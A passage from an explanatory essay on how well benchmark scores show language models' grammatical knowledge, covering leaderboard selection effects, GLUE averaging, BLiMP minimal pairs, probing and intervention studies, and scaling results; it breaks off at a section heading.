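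To test how selection alone could affect scores, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between those. In a simulation, the best score rose with the number of variants, but the paper is inconsistent about how much. It gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

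In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulated gains depended on a spread that Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. By LMArena's analysis, a model picked from 50 tests gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in. On the usual Elo scale, an 11-point lead means winning 51.6 percent of votes. LMArena also noted that the two identical copies had overlapping error ranges, and said that any developer could test variants.

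LMArena is right that fresh votes correct gains that come from luck, and its objection to the simulation is fair. But overlapping error ranges don't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the better score is selecting for luck within the error range. Fresh votes also take time to correct a score, and a new model gets the most attention on the day of its release. Arena's April 2026 policy still allows several private variants but marks a score as preliminary until enough votes arrive after the release.

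Testing several variants of one model gives a smaller advantage than testing the same number of independent models, because the variants tend to get the same items right and wrong. Yang and Chen calculated that 27 related variants have about the same effect as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the variants are.

Votes also don't measure grammar. Fluent answers have few grammatical errors, so visitors probably choose between them on other grounds, such as content, tone or length. Even a large, lasting lead on Arena would be weak evidence that a model knows English better than other models do.

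### Averaging over tasks

GLUE's overall score counts CoLA as one task in nine. A model that gains one point on each of the other eight tasks and loses seven points on CoLA still improves its average by 0.1. Something similar, though milder, happened among the leading entries on the GLUE leaderboard of 25 July 2019:

| Entry | GLUE average | CoLA | WNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALICE | 86.3 | 68.6 | 80.8 | 83.5 |
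| MT-DNN | 87.6 | 68.4 | 89.0 | 86.3 |
| XLNet | 88.4 | 67.8 | 90.4 | 86.3 |
| RoBERTa | 88.5 | 67.8 | 89.0 | 88.2 |

The average rose by 2.2 points from ALICE to RoBERTa, and WNLI alone contributed 0.9 of those points. The CoLA score fell by 0.8, which is well within sampling error, so the four entries were probably about equally good at judging grammar. Over a longer period, CoLA scores did rise with the records, but the averages alone don't show which records came with better grammar judgments.

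Equal weighting also means that most of the noise comes from the small tasks. WNLI has a standard error of 2.5 points at 90 percent accuracy, and CoLA's is about 2.3. Averaged over GLUE's nine tasks, these two alone give the overall score a standard error of nearly 0.4 points, compared with ALBERT's record margin of 0.6 points.

Averages hide differences within a single benchmark too. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model that scored 54 percent overall on a mathematics test, but between 27 and 74 percent on its separate topics. The average score on a grammar test likewise hides differences between constructions.

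### Whether a benchmark measures what it names

A score can be accurate, honestly chosen and free of leakage, and still measure something other than what the benchmark's name suggests. Psychologists call the link between a test and the ability it claims to measure construct validity. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences. Of these papers, 53.4 percent gave some evidence of construct validity, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Most papers defined the ability being tested, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. These judgements are partly subjective, and two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately.

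The "language understanding" in GLUE's title covers several abilities besides grammar. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such components separately. If a test requires facts about the world but isn't meant to measure knowledge of them, its makers should test models on those facts alone and take the result into account. A test used to support a claim about grammar should therefore use items whose answers don't depend on such facts.

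Leaderboards still have a use that doesn't depend on construct validity. *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* (2021) recommends more detailed evaluation, but acknowledges that a single score lets people compare models at a glance and gives outsiders a clear picture of performance. LMArena similarly says that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. For a task like those in the test, the model that does better is the better choice, even if it won because it knows more facts or had better post-training.

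Luck and leaked answers mislead buyers as well as researchers. Xu and colleagues suggest that leaderboards should publish groups of models that the data can't rank against each other. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading group has 13 models. Each of the two models tied for first place has only about a 30 percent chance of staying there on a new sample of tasks, so a buyer could reasonably choose among the 13 by price.

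## Testing grammar directly

To measure grammar on its own, researchers compare the probabilities that a model gives to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, train a classifier to read grammatical information from the model's vectors, or alter those vectors and see how this affects its output.

### Comparing two sentences

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one point, one grammatical and one not, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model that predicts the next word also gives every sentence a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. With invented numbers:

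| Word | "...themselves" | "...herself" |
|---|---|---|
| Many | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| girls | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| insulted | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| themselves / herself | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| full stop | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Whole sentence | 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>−14</sup> |

The grammatical sentence is 25 times as probable, so the model passes. It would also pass with a probability of 0.0013 for "themselves", because the test checks only which sentence is more probable. A model's score is the percentage of pairs it passes, and random guessing scores about 50%. For a gap-filling model like BERT, testers hide each word in turn and add up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the hidden words.

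Sentences have to be compared in pairs because probability also depends on length, how common the words are and how likely the event is. A grammatical sentence about an ocelot's podiatrist could be less probable than "The keys is lost." Pairs with nearly the same meaning remove most of these influences. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) used 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese and found that probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences were not paired.

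*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, a widely used collection of such items. It has 67 paradigms, each with 1,000 pairs that test one construction, and groups them into 12 phenomena. Here are six of the 12:

| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. |
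| Binding (what a pronoun can refer to) | Carlos said that Lori helped him. | Carlos said that Lori helped himself. |
| Argument structure (which verbs take an object) | Rose wasn't disturbing Mark. | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. |
| Negative polarity (where words like "ever" can appear) | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. |
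| Islands (phrases that a question word can't leave) | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? |

BLiMP, unlike CoLA, requires no fine-tuning, so labelled examples can't add to a model's score.

Linguists wrote templates for the pairs, and a program filled them with words from a list of more than 3,000. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the resulting sentences vary little in structure and often describe implausible events. The implausibility matters less, since both sentences in a pair are equally implausible. But with so little variety in structure, a model could pass all 1,000 pairs in a paradigm and still break the same rule in a sentence built differently.

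BLiMP's human baseline depends on how agreement is measured. Twenty people each judged five pairs from every paradigm. Individuals agreed with the labels 88.6 percent of the time, and the majority vote agreed 96.4 percent of the time, so a model that scores 92 percent is above the individual baseline but below the majority one. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, suggest that the majority vote may be the better baseline. They also cite the objection that people can judge a single sentence without seeing its counterpart, which BLiMP never requires of a model.

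### Wording and scoring

A model can pass a paradigm without knowing the rule behind it. A question word such as "what" needs a gap later in the sentence, a place where a noun phrase would normally stand. "Brett knew what many waiters find" has one after "find". "Brett knew that many waiters find" is ungrammatical because it has the gap but no question word. Warstadt and colleagues found that the models they tested failed on pairs like this but mostly passed when the bad sentence had a question word and no gap, like "Brett knew what many waiters find the keys." A fixed preference for "that" over "what" would produce both results. Testing only the pairs without gaps would have made the models seem to know the rule.

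The scoring method can also change the result. Testers can compare the probabilities of whole sentences or only of the word that differs. Suppose that after "The cats" a model gives "is" a probability of 0.02 and "are" 0.01. It fails the single-word comparison. But if it then gives "numerous" a probability of 0.0001 after "is" and 0.001 after "are", it passes the whole-sentence comparison, because "The cats are numerous" is five times as probable as "The cats is numerous". Warstadt and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar results on average but sometimes differed on particular constructions. For example, the model Transformer-XL did much worse on subject-verb agreement when they compared whole sentences.

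A dispute over GPT-2 shows how much these choices can change a conclusion. It concerns sentences like "The investigators know who the story about __ is likely to damage __ severely", where "who" stands for both missing phrases. English normally forbids a gap inside a subject such as "the story about __", but the second gap makes this one acceptable. Linguists call the first gap a parasitic gap.

In 2024, Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir reported that GPT-2 mostly failed on such sentences. They measured surprisal, which is −log<sub>2</sub> of a word's probability, in bits. One item compared "I know who Bob's talking to is about to bother soon" with the ungrammatical version that has "you" after "bother". After "bother", GPT-2 gave "you" a surprisal of 4.1 bits (a probability of about 1 in 18) and "soon" 23.0 bits (about 1 in 8 million), so it appeared to strongly prefer the ungrammatical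 sentence. But "soon" is an unlikely word after "bother" regardless of grammar. Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Exploring Gaps in the APS*, found an average difference of about 11.5 bits between the two kinds of word across the 8,064 items.

Lan and colleagues had tried to correct for this with a second measure, which checks whether GPT-2 accepts the gap more readily after "who" than after "that". In the example, the surprisal of "you" minus that of "soon" is −18.8 bits with "who" and −17.6 with "that", so GPT-2 fails here as well. Pistotti and colleagues wrote new sentences with Gemini 2.5, checked them by hand and kept 33 sets. GPT-2 scored far higher on them by both measures:

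| Measure | Original sentences | New sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the grammatical continuation | 5.6% | 51.5% |
| Accepts the gap more readily after "who" than after "that" | 68.8% | 87.9% |

They then ran a cleaner test, in which the sentences differed only in using "who" or "that" and the scored words were identical. When there was a gap after "damage", the next word was less surprising with "who" than with "that", by 2.6 bits with the parasitic gap and 3.5 without it. When a noun phrase filled that place, the phrase was more surprising with "who", by 1.3 bits with the parasitic gap and 4.2 without it. All four differences were statistically significant.

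Pistotti and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has robust knowledge of how question words and gaps work. Their evidence is good, though it comes from only 33 sets of sentences. The evidence is weaker for parasitic gaps, because a model that predicted a gap after the main verb whenever it had seen "who" would pass all four tests without knowing anything special about the gap in the subject.

### Asking for a judgement

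Testers can also ask a model whether a sentence is good English. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared this method with measuring probabilities. For a pair such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", they compared the probabilities of the two sentences, asked the model about each sentence separately, and asked it which of the two was better. They tested six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families on 735 pairs, some from BLiMP and the rest from a similar test.

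Probabilities nearly always gave the best scores. Models that did better than chance were more accurate when the prompt showed both sentences than when it showed one. The models' answers also agreed less with their probabilities as the question moved further from predicting the next word. Answering a question about a sentence takes an additional skill, since the model has to report a distinction it may already make when it predicts words. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) reports that extra demands like this hide what smaller models can do.

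Hu and Levy therefore warn that a wrong answer to a prompt isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. They suggest treating a model's probabilities as its competence and its answers as its performance, a distinction linguists make for people. Katzir disagrees and argues that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, because more time or resources can't help it recover from a mistake. That argument is less convincing for models that reason before they answer, since the additional steps often correct mistakes.

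The experiment covered only three kinds of prompt, without solved examples, and left out chat models because OpenAI didn't provide their probabilities. Two days before a conference accepted the paper, OpenAI stopped providing arbitrary word probabilities for one of its older models. When a model's probabilities aren't available, outsiders can only test it by asking questions, so a low score could come from weak grammar or from difficulty with the question.

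### Training a probe

Researchers run annotated sentences through the model without changing its weights and save each word's vector. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a word's part of speech from its vector alone, and measure its accuracy on new sentences. In "the Met is closing soon", only the surrounding words reveal that "Met" is a noun and not a form of "meet". If the probe labels such words correctly, the model must have put that information into their vectors. *Holmes*, by Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, is a benchmark that uses probes on 208 datasets to measure knowledge of language separately from the ability to follow instructions.

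But a probe is itself a trained model and may learn the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. "Dog" might always get tag 17 and "ran" always tag 3. The tags have no connection with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. They tested probes on ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT:

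| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with 1,000 units can memorise almost anything. Selectivity can also change which part of a model looks best. ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

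*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the way to check a probe. But low selectivity may partly reflect the model and not just the probe. Control tags depend on the word's identity, so they are easier to learn from a model whose vectors preserve that identity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5 percent on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although other tests suggested the opposite.

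### When the probe score hardly moves

The data that researchers use to test a probe can also hide changes in the model. Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2021), in *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?*, fine-tuned BERT to answer questions about a passage. They then did it again with random noun phrases as the "correct" answers, which forced the model to learn wrong connections. Afterwards they trained standard probes on each version:

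| BERT | Question answering | Part of speech | Names | Who did what to whom | Do two phrases refer to the same thing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 96.1 | 93.0 | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| Trained on correct answers | 81.9 | 95.3 | 92.4 | 79.9 | 81.2 |
| Trained on random answers | 7.4 | 91.7 | 86.8 | 74.8 | 78.9 |

Question answering collapsed, while the probe scores fell by only 2 to 7 points. This alone doesn't discredit the probes, since a model could learn to give nonsense answers and keep its grammar. A second experiment casts more doubt on them. It used questions that require working out what a pronoun refers to, after removing those a model could answer without doing so. A fully fine-tuned BERT scored 38.4, and a BERT with frozen weights, where only the added layers were trained, scored 6.8. Yet the probe for whether two phrases refer to the same thing scored 83.1 on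 the first model and 81.7 on the second.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues traced the problem to the probes' test data. A simple rule that repeats the label an item had in training, and otherwise guesses labels according to their frequency, scores 88.7 on parts of speech and 78.1 on the reference task. BERT scores only 7.4 and 3.1 points higher. Training on random answers removed more than half of BERT's advantage over this rule on both tasks, although the raw scores look stable.

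Harder items showed the changes more clearly. On pairs of phrases that do refer to the same thing, the best fine-tuned model improved on the original BERT by 13.3 points, compared with 1.9 points over the whole test. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, similarly found that after they removed such biases, even simple probes clearly separated trained models from random ones. Without these checks, a probe can also detect structure that the model had no way to learn, as happened with the RoBERTa that Sinha and colleagues trained on randomly drawn words.

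Even a careful probe shows only that a model contains information about syntax. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that the accuracy of three kinds of syntax probe on 32 open models did not predict the models' accuracy on BLiMP, either overall or for individual phenomena. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 studies of syntax in Transformers. Of the 147 that used probes, 85 percent reported success, with little difference between phenomena. In studies that measured the models' behaviour instead, some phenomena were clearly harder than others.

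### Removing or altering the information

Researchers can test whether a model uses grammatical information by removing that information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's vectors. The probe's weights give the directions it uses to predict the property, and they removed those directions from every vector. For example, if the vector is (3, 4) and the probe relies on the direction (1, 0), removing that direction leaves (0, 4). The researchers then trained a new probe on the altered vectors and repeated the process until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the altered vectors to BERT's last step, which predicts words.

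Any large change to the vectors could harm prediction, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a control. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly. That figure is high because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
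| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Names | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Removing information about part of speech hurt performance a great deal. Removing information about where phrases start did no harm, although a probe could identify phrase starts 85 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for always giving the most common answer. When the researchers hid the words, as in pre-training, removing part of speech also lowered accuracy sharply, from 57.0 to 33.3 percent, while removing phrase starts lowered it only from 57.7 to 56.9 percent.

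The last row of the table is hard to interpret because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors, leaving little information of any kind, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find. Elazar and colleagues point out that, because they altered only the final vectors, the result for phrase starts doesn't rule out that BERT uses phrase starts in earlier layers.

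Other interventions switch off parts of the model. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights. The units are the individual numbers in each layer's output. For each BLiMP paradigm, they used half of the pairs to find the 1 percent of units that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then set those units to zero and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 when they switched off random units. The average drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma.

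They also found that different kinds of agreement, such as "these casseroles disgust" and "that chair", partly rely on the same units. Paradigms from different agreement categories shared 15 to 23 percent of their units, while agreement and non-agreement paradigms shared 6 to 8 percent. This suggests that the models treat agreement as one category to some extent. But when they replaced nouns or verbs with other words without breaking any rule, the units they found overlapped with the agreement units by 13 percent, so some agreement units may respond to unexpected words in general. The evidence for sharing is also mostly correlational. A stronger test would switch off the units for subject-verb agreement and check whether the models get worse at the other kinds.

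Researchers can also alter information instead of deleting it. Graichen and colleagues describe a study that located the components of Gemma 2B responsible for subject-verb agreement. Shifting these components' activity on Spanish sentences towards the pattern for English ones switched the predicted verb between singular and plural. In the review, 19 percent of the studies intervened in a model, and the rest only observed.

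### What a test needs before it supports a claim

Minimal pairs can support a developer's claim that a new model knows more about agreement than the one it replaces, if both models face the same pairs and the testers compare probabilities, preferably from the base models. Each rule needs several paradigms, including some where a simple preference for one word gives the wrong answer. Testers should score words that are identical in both sentences wherever possible. Some items should use invented words, because a model may have memorised which common nouns and verbs go together. Graichen and colleagues note that accuracy on agreement often drops with rare or made-up words. The new model's lead should also hold across several training runs, because scores on single constructions vary so much between runs.

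To show that a model represents agreement internally, a probe has to beat both a control task and a rule that only memorises, on items that the rule gets wrong. Showing that the model uses this information requires an intervention, tested on new sentences and compared with a random change of the same size.

Researchers also have to intervene while the model performs the task that the claim is about. Elazar and colleagues measured word prediction, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured accuracy on BLiMP, so neither study shows that a model uses grammar to answer MNLI questions. To credit a record MNLI score to grammar, researchers would have to remove grammatical information while the model takes that test and find that its lead over the previous record-holder shrinks.

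## What direct tests show across successive models

If record scores reflect better knowledge of language, the models that set them should also do better on minimal pairs and probes. On GLUE, the larger RoBERTa led the larger BERT by eight points. On BLiMP, a collection of English minimal pairs, the smaller RoBERTa scored 85.4 percent and the smaller BERT scored 84.2 percent. RoBERTa was about seven points better on the two groups of pairs that involve question words, but 4.5 points worse on binding, the rules for what a pronoun can refer to. The BLiMP figures come from *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020), which examined what a model learns as the amount of training text increases.

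### Learning curves

Zhang and colleagues tested 12 models with RoBERTa's design, three trained on each of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the published smaller RoBERTa, which was trained on about 30 billion words. They evaluated every model with probes for ten linguistic properties, on BLiMP, and, after fine-tuning, on five SuperGLUE tasks. The BLiMP scores below are averages over the three models trained on each amount of text.

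| Words of training text | All of BLiMP | Subject-verb agreement | Question words and their gaps | Islands | Quantifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 58.6 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 49.3 | 65.8 |
| 10 million | 72.0 | 77.5 | 66.6 | 50.6 | 61.3 |
| 100 million | 78.4 | 84.2 | 76.6 | 62.0 | 62.4 |
| 1 billion | 81.8 | 89.5 | 82.8 | 66.5 | 67.0 |
| 30 billion (RoBERTa) | 85.4 | 91.9 | 90.1 | 80.7 | 69.8 |
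| People | 88.6 | 90.9 | 86.9 | 84.9 | 86.6 |

The first tenfold increase in text added 13 points to the total, the second added 6 and the third added 3. Probe scores levelled off even earlier. Zhang and colleagues estimated that 90 percent of the attainable improvement came within the first 20 million words, which is in the range of what a human learner hears.

On most of the five SuperGLUE tasks, by contrast, scores rose fastest after the first billion words and had not clearly levelled off at 30 billion. Zhang and colleagues concluded that some other kind of knowledge was probably driving the recent gains on such benchmarks. They mainly suspected common sense, because the one probe that required it, a set of pronoun problems, improved noticeably only between 1 and 30 billion words. But that probe gave noisy results, and the researchers also suggested that a model may represent a grammatical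 feature long before it uses it. They cite an experiment in which RoBERTa needed far more text to learn to prefer linguistic features over surface ones than to learn to extract them.

The learning curves also flatten less than the averages suggest. Scores on islands rose 14 points between 1 billion and 30 billion words, nearly as much as the 17 points they gained between 1 million and 1 billion. The gap with the human score on the whole test shrank from 10 points at 100 million words to 3 at 30 billion. Some of this late gain could come from the kind of text rather than the amount, because RoBERTa also trained on news and web pages and the smaller models did not.

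More text may not be the reason for the SuperGLUE gains. Raffel and colleagues found that T5 models trained on about 500 million distinct words did about as well on later tasks as models trained on 34 billion, when both trained for the same number of steps. Zhang and colleagues' small models stopped training early, so their low SuperGLUE scores may be partly due to short training.

Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in small Romanian models. In *BLiMP-RO*, they trained GPT-2 and a related design from scratch on up to about 10 million words of captions from children's videos. Accuracy on their Romanian minimal pairs rose by about 9 points for each tenfold increase in captions. The kind of text also mattered, since a corpus designed to resemble a child's input generally worked better than the same amount of captions.

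### When word prediction gets worse

Training on more text improves both a model's word prediction and its grammar, so it is hard to tell whether one needs the other. In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) damaged models instead, to test whether a network can predict words well only if it has rediscovered the structures that linguists describe. They pruned a RoBERTa, a translation network called CoVe and a simple set of word vectors, and retrained what was left. At each stage they compared the loss with scores on probes or, for the word vectors, on word-similarity and analogy tests.

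The researchers could remove up to 60 percent of the weights with little effect on prediction. When they removed more, the loss rose and the probe scores mostly fell. Scores for identifying phrases fell faster than scores for parts of speech. CoVe was a partial exception. Its probe scores showed no clear relation to its loss while the loss was still low, and its scores for parts of speech and names hardly fell, probably because the probe also received word vectors that they had left unpruned.

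Nikoulina and colleagues also offered a proof, which works like a budget. Let H be the information in a sentence, in bits, and let ρ be the share of it that a linguistic annotation carries, such as a part-of-speech tag for every word. A vector that contains no trace of the annotation can hold at most (1 − ρ)H bits. If the model's original vector held σH bits about a particular word, removing the annotation must cost it at least

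(ρ + σ − 1)H

bits, provided this number is positive. Suppose a sentence contains 100 bits and the vector provides 10 bits about one word. If the annotation carries 95 bits, the stripped vector can hold no more than 5, so the model loses at least 5. If the annotation carries 30 bits, the stripped vector could still hold 70, and the proof sets no minimum loss.

One word is a small part of a long sentence, so σ is usually small and the proof covers only annotations that nearly determine the text. Part-of-speech tags are far from determining it, since many sentences share the same sequence of tags. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof. When Nikoulina and colleagues removed annotations from BERT's vectors, removing those that carried more information about the text raised the loss more.

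Together with the learning curves, this supports the view that a model of a given design learns more structure as it gets better at predicting words. It doesn't help much in comparing record-holders. A pruned RoBERTa has a different loss from the original because pruning damaged it, whereas two leaderboard entries may differ in design, fine-tuning and luck.

### Uneven grammar in larger models

The most useful comparison across model generations comes from Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*. They set the total BLiMP score beside the scores on four of its paradigms, all ones on which models usually do badly:

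- **"Only" and "ever"**: "Only" makes "ever" possible in "Only the doctors she trusts ever called", but not in "The doctors only she trusts ever called".
- **Fronted reflexives**: "It's herself that Karen blamed" is acceptable, but "It's herself that blamed Karen" is not.
- **"There" and quantifiers**: "There is each book on the table" is ungrammatical.
- **Subject islands**: A question word can't come from inside a clause that serves as the subject.

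| Model | Training tokens | All of BLiMP | "Only" and "ever" | Fronted reflexives | "There" and quantifiers | Subject islands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 100 million | 74.8 | 20.9 | 37.2 | 23.4 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 10 billion | 80.1 | 57.8 | 36.2 | 23.2 | 44.5 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion weights | 15 trillion | 81.5 | 63.2 | 53.6 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | over 15 trillion | 83.4 | 61.3 | 55.0 | 62.3 | 56.4 |
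| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | over 15 trillion | 84.2 | 63.8 | 49.6 | 57.6 | 49.9 |

The largest Llama 3 was trained on over 1,500 times as much text as the better-trained GPT-2 and has more than 500 times as many weights, yet it scored only four points higher. Anyone who has used both models knows that the Llama is far more capable. It also did worse than the smaller Llama on three of the four difficult paradigms, and on two of them it scored at chance level.

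A low score on a paradigm doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. According to *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), in nearly all the models tested, a probe separates grammatical and ungrammatical sentences better than probability does on some BLiMP paradigms. Probability does better on other paradigms and on average. So the two Llama models may represent some of these distinctions even when their predictions don't reflect them.

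### Adding a few sentences to the training text

Renduchintala and Bhatia suspected that the constructions were too rare in web text. To test this, they trained new copies of the smaller-data GPT-2 for each of the nine paradigms on which it had scored below 50 percent. They replaced 1 percent of the 100 million training tokens with documents that a larger model had generated for the test. These documents covered many genres and together contained about 3,000 sentences with the target construction. As a control, they trained another copy with the same amount of generated text that lacked the construction.

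| Paradigm | Web text only | 1% untargeted text | 0.01% targeted text | 1% targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only" and "ever" | 20.9 | 17.0 | 41.9 | 69.4 |
| "There" and quantifiers | 23.4 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 51.8 |
| "What" or "that" before a distant gap | 23.8 | 24.6 | 26.4 | 41.2 |
| "Ever" in questions | 30.8 | 25.2 | 38.1 | 44.2 |
| Fronted reflexives | 37.2 | 44.7 | 72.3 | 78.9 |
| Subject islands | 40.4 | 31.3 | 40.5 | 52.2 |
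| Question word split from its noun | 45.3 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 63.2 |
| The same, with two joined clauses | 46.5 | 40.7 | 52.7 | 62.4 |
| Reflexive with a misleading noun nearby | 49.0 | 50.4 | 46.1 | 46.0 |

Averaged over the nine paradigms, accuracy rose from 35 to 57 percent. About 30 example sentences, the smallest number tested, were enough for most of that gain. On fronted reflexives, GPT-2, with 124 million weights, scored 29 points higher than Llama 3, with 70 billion.

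Eight of the nine paradigms improved substantially, as Renduchintala and Bhatia say, but only four ended up well above chance. The smaller gains are also uncertain, because the untargeted text alone lowered two scores by 9 and 11 points. The 12-point gain on subject islands could therefore be partly noise.

It is harder to tell whether the additional sentences taught the model grammar or only how to pass the test. The generated documents read like ordinary prose and drew on 10,000 common words, so the model couldn't have memorised BLiMP's sentences from them. But the instructions for writing them included the sentence pattern of the paradigm being tested. A score of 21 percent also means the model consistently preferred the wrong sentence, and a few examples may reverse a simple preference without teaching the rule behind it. Thirty sentences seem very few for learning how reflexives work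 in general, unless the model had already learned most of it from other constructions.

A fair test would apply the same rule to sentences built differently. Renduchintala and Bhatia have partial evidence of this kind. Adding text for one paradigm often improved scores on related ones, although it sometimes lowered them. The added text therefore probably taught a mixture of the rule and the particular sentence pattern. Either way, a model's score on a construction depends heavily on how often that construction occurred in its training text, which developers change from one model to the next for reasons unrelated to grammar.

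### Evidence that larger models know more grammar

The best evidence for real progress comes from a review by Graichen and colleagues, who pooled BLiMP results from 25 papers. In 7 of the 11 categories they compared, the best model matched or beat the human score. Only 8 of 368 results fell below the baseline. Median scores were above 85 percent in all the agreement categories but below 75 percent in binding, quantifiers, islands and several others.

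Larger models and models trained on more text generally scored higher. A model that did well in one category also tended to do well in the others, which suggests that much of the difference between models is in general grammatical ability. This is the strongest evidence in the literature that scaling improves models' grammar as a whole.

But the gains are small at the scale of current models. In the regression that Graichen and colleagues fitted to 134 average scores, an additional trillion tokens is associated with about 2 more points. Models that predict the next word score about 9 points lower than gap-filling models trained on the same amount of text. That helps explain why the top scorer among models with complete results was the large RoBERTa from 2019, which is no longer a leading model. The review's search ended in July 2025, and 58 percent of its results concern BERT and its close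 relatives, so it provides little evidence about the newest systems.

An earlier study, *Life after BERT* (Lialin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), found no such trend. It tested 29 models from eight families and reported that size, design and amount of training text rarely predicted performance on specific skills. Bigger versions of GPT-2 and ALBERT did no better than smaller ones. This evidence is weaker than the review's because the study tested at most four sizes in each family, and most of its tasks, such as choosing "younger" or "older" in a comparison of two ages, required reasoning more than grammar.

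*QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of a single language, compared 77 open models on 1,761 minimal pairs in Quebec French, covering 20 phenomena. The pairs came from a language-advice website run by the Quebec government, and twelve native speakers judged each one. Accuracy rose with size among smaller models, then leveled off at 85 to 90 percent from about 10 billion weights. When all 20 phenomena count equally, the smallest Bloom model, with 560 million weights, scored 84.1 percent, and Qwen2.5 with 72 billion weights scored 90.1 percent. The majority vote of the human judges scored 88.1 percent.

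The models generally lagged furthest behind people on two phenomena. On pairs where the right answer depends on a word's meaning, the best models reached about 75 percent, compared with 81 percent for people. On prepositions left without their object, Qwen2.5-72B got 60 percent right and Bloom-560M 21 percent, compared with 84 percent for people. Beauchemin and colleagues describe both phenomena as a hard limit for current models, but that is too strong for the prepositions. The judges agreed with each other least on those pairs (about 70 percent of the time), and the website gives rules for correct usage, which speakers don't always follow. A model trained on how people write could reasonably prefer the sentence that the rules reject.

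Leakage could also have raised the scores. The website is public and marks correct examples in green and incorrect ones in red, so some of the models may have trained on the pairs with their labels.

Beauchemin and colleagues also found that post-training can damage grammar. Their main example is Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights on standard negation. Its score fell from 96.5 to 85.1 percent according to the paper's text, but from 94.7 to 89.5 according to its results table, a loss of 6 of 114 pairs. The overall loss was small. Over all 20 phenomena, the post-trained model averaged 88.0 percent and the base model 88.6, and the post-trained model did better on eight of them.

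### Asking the newest models to analyse language

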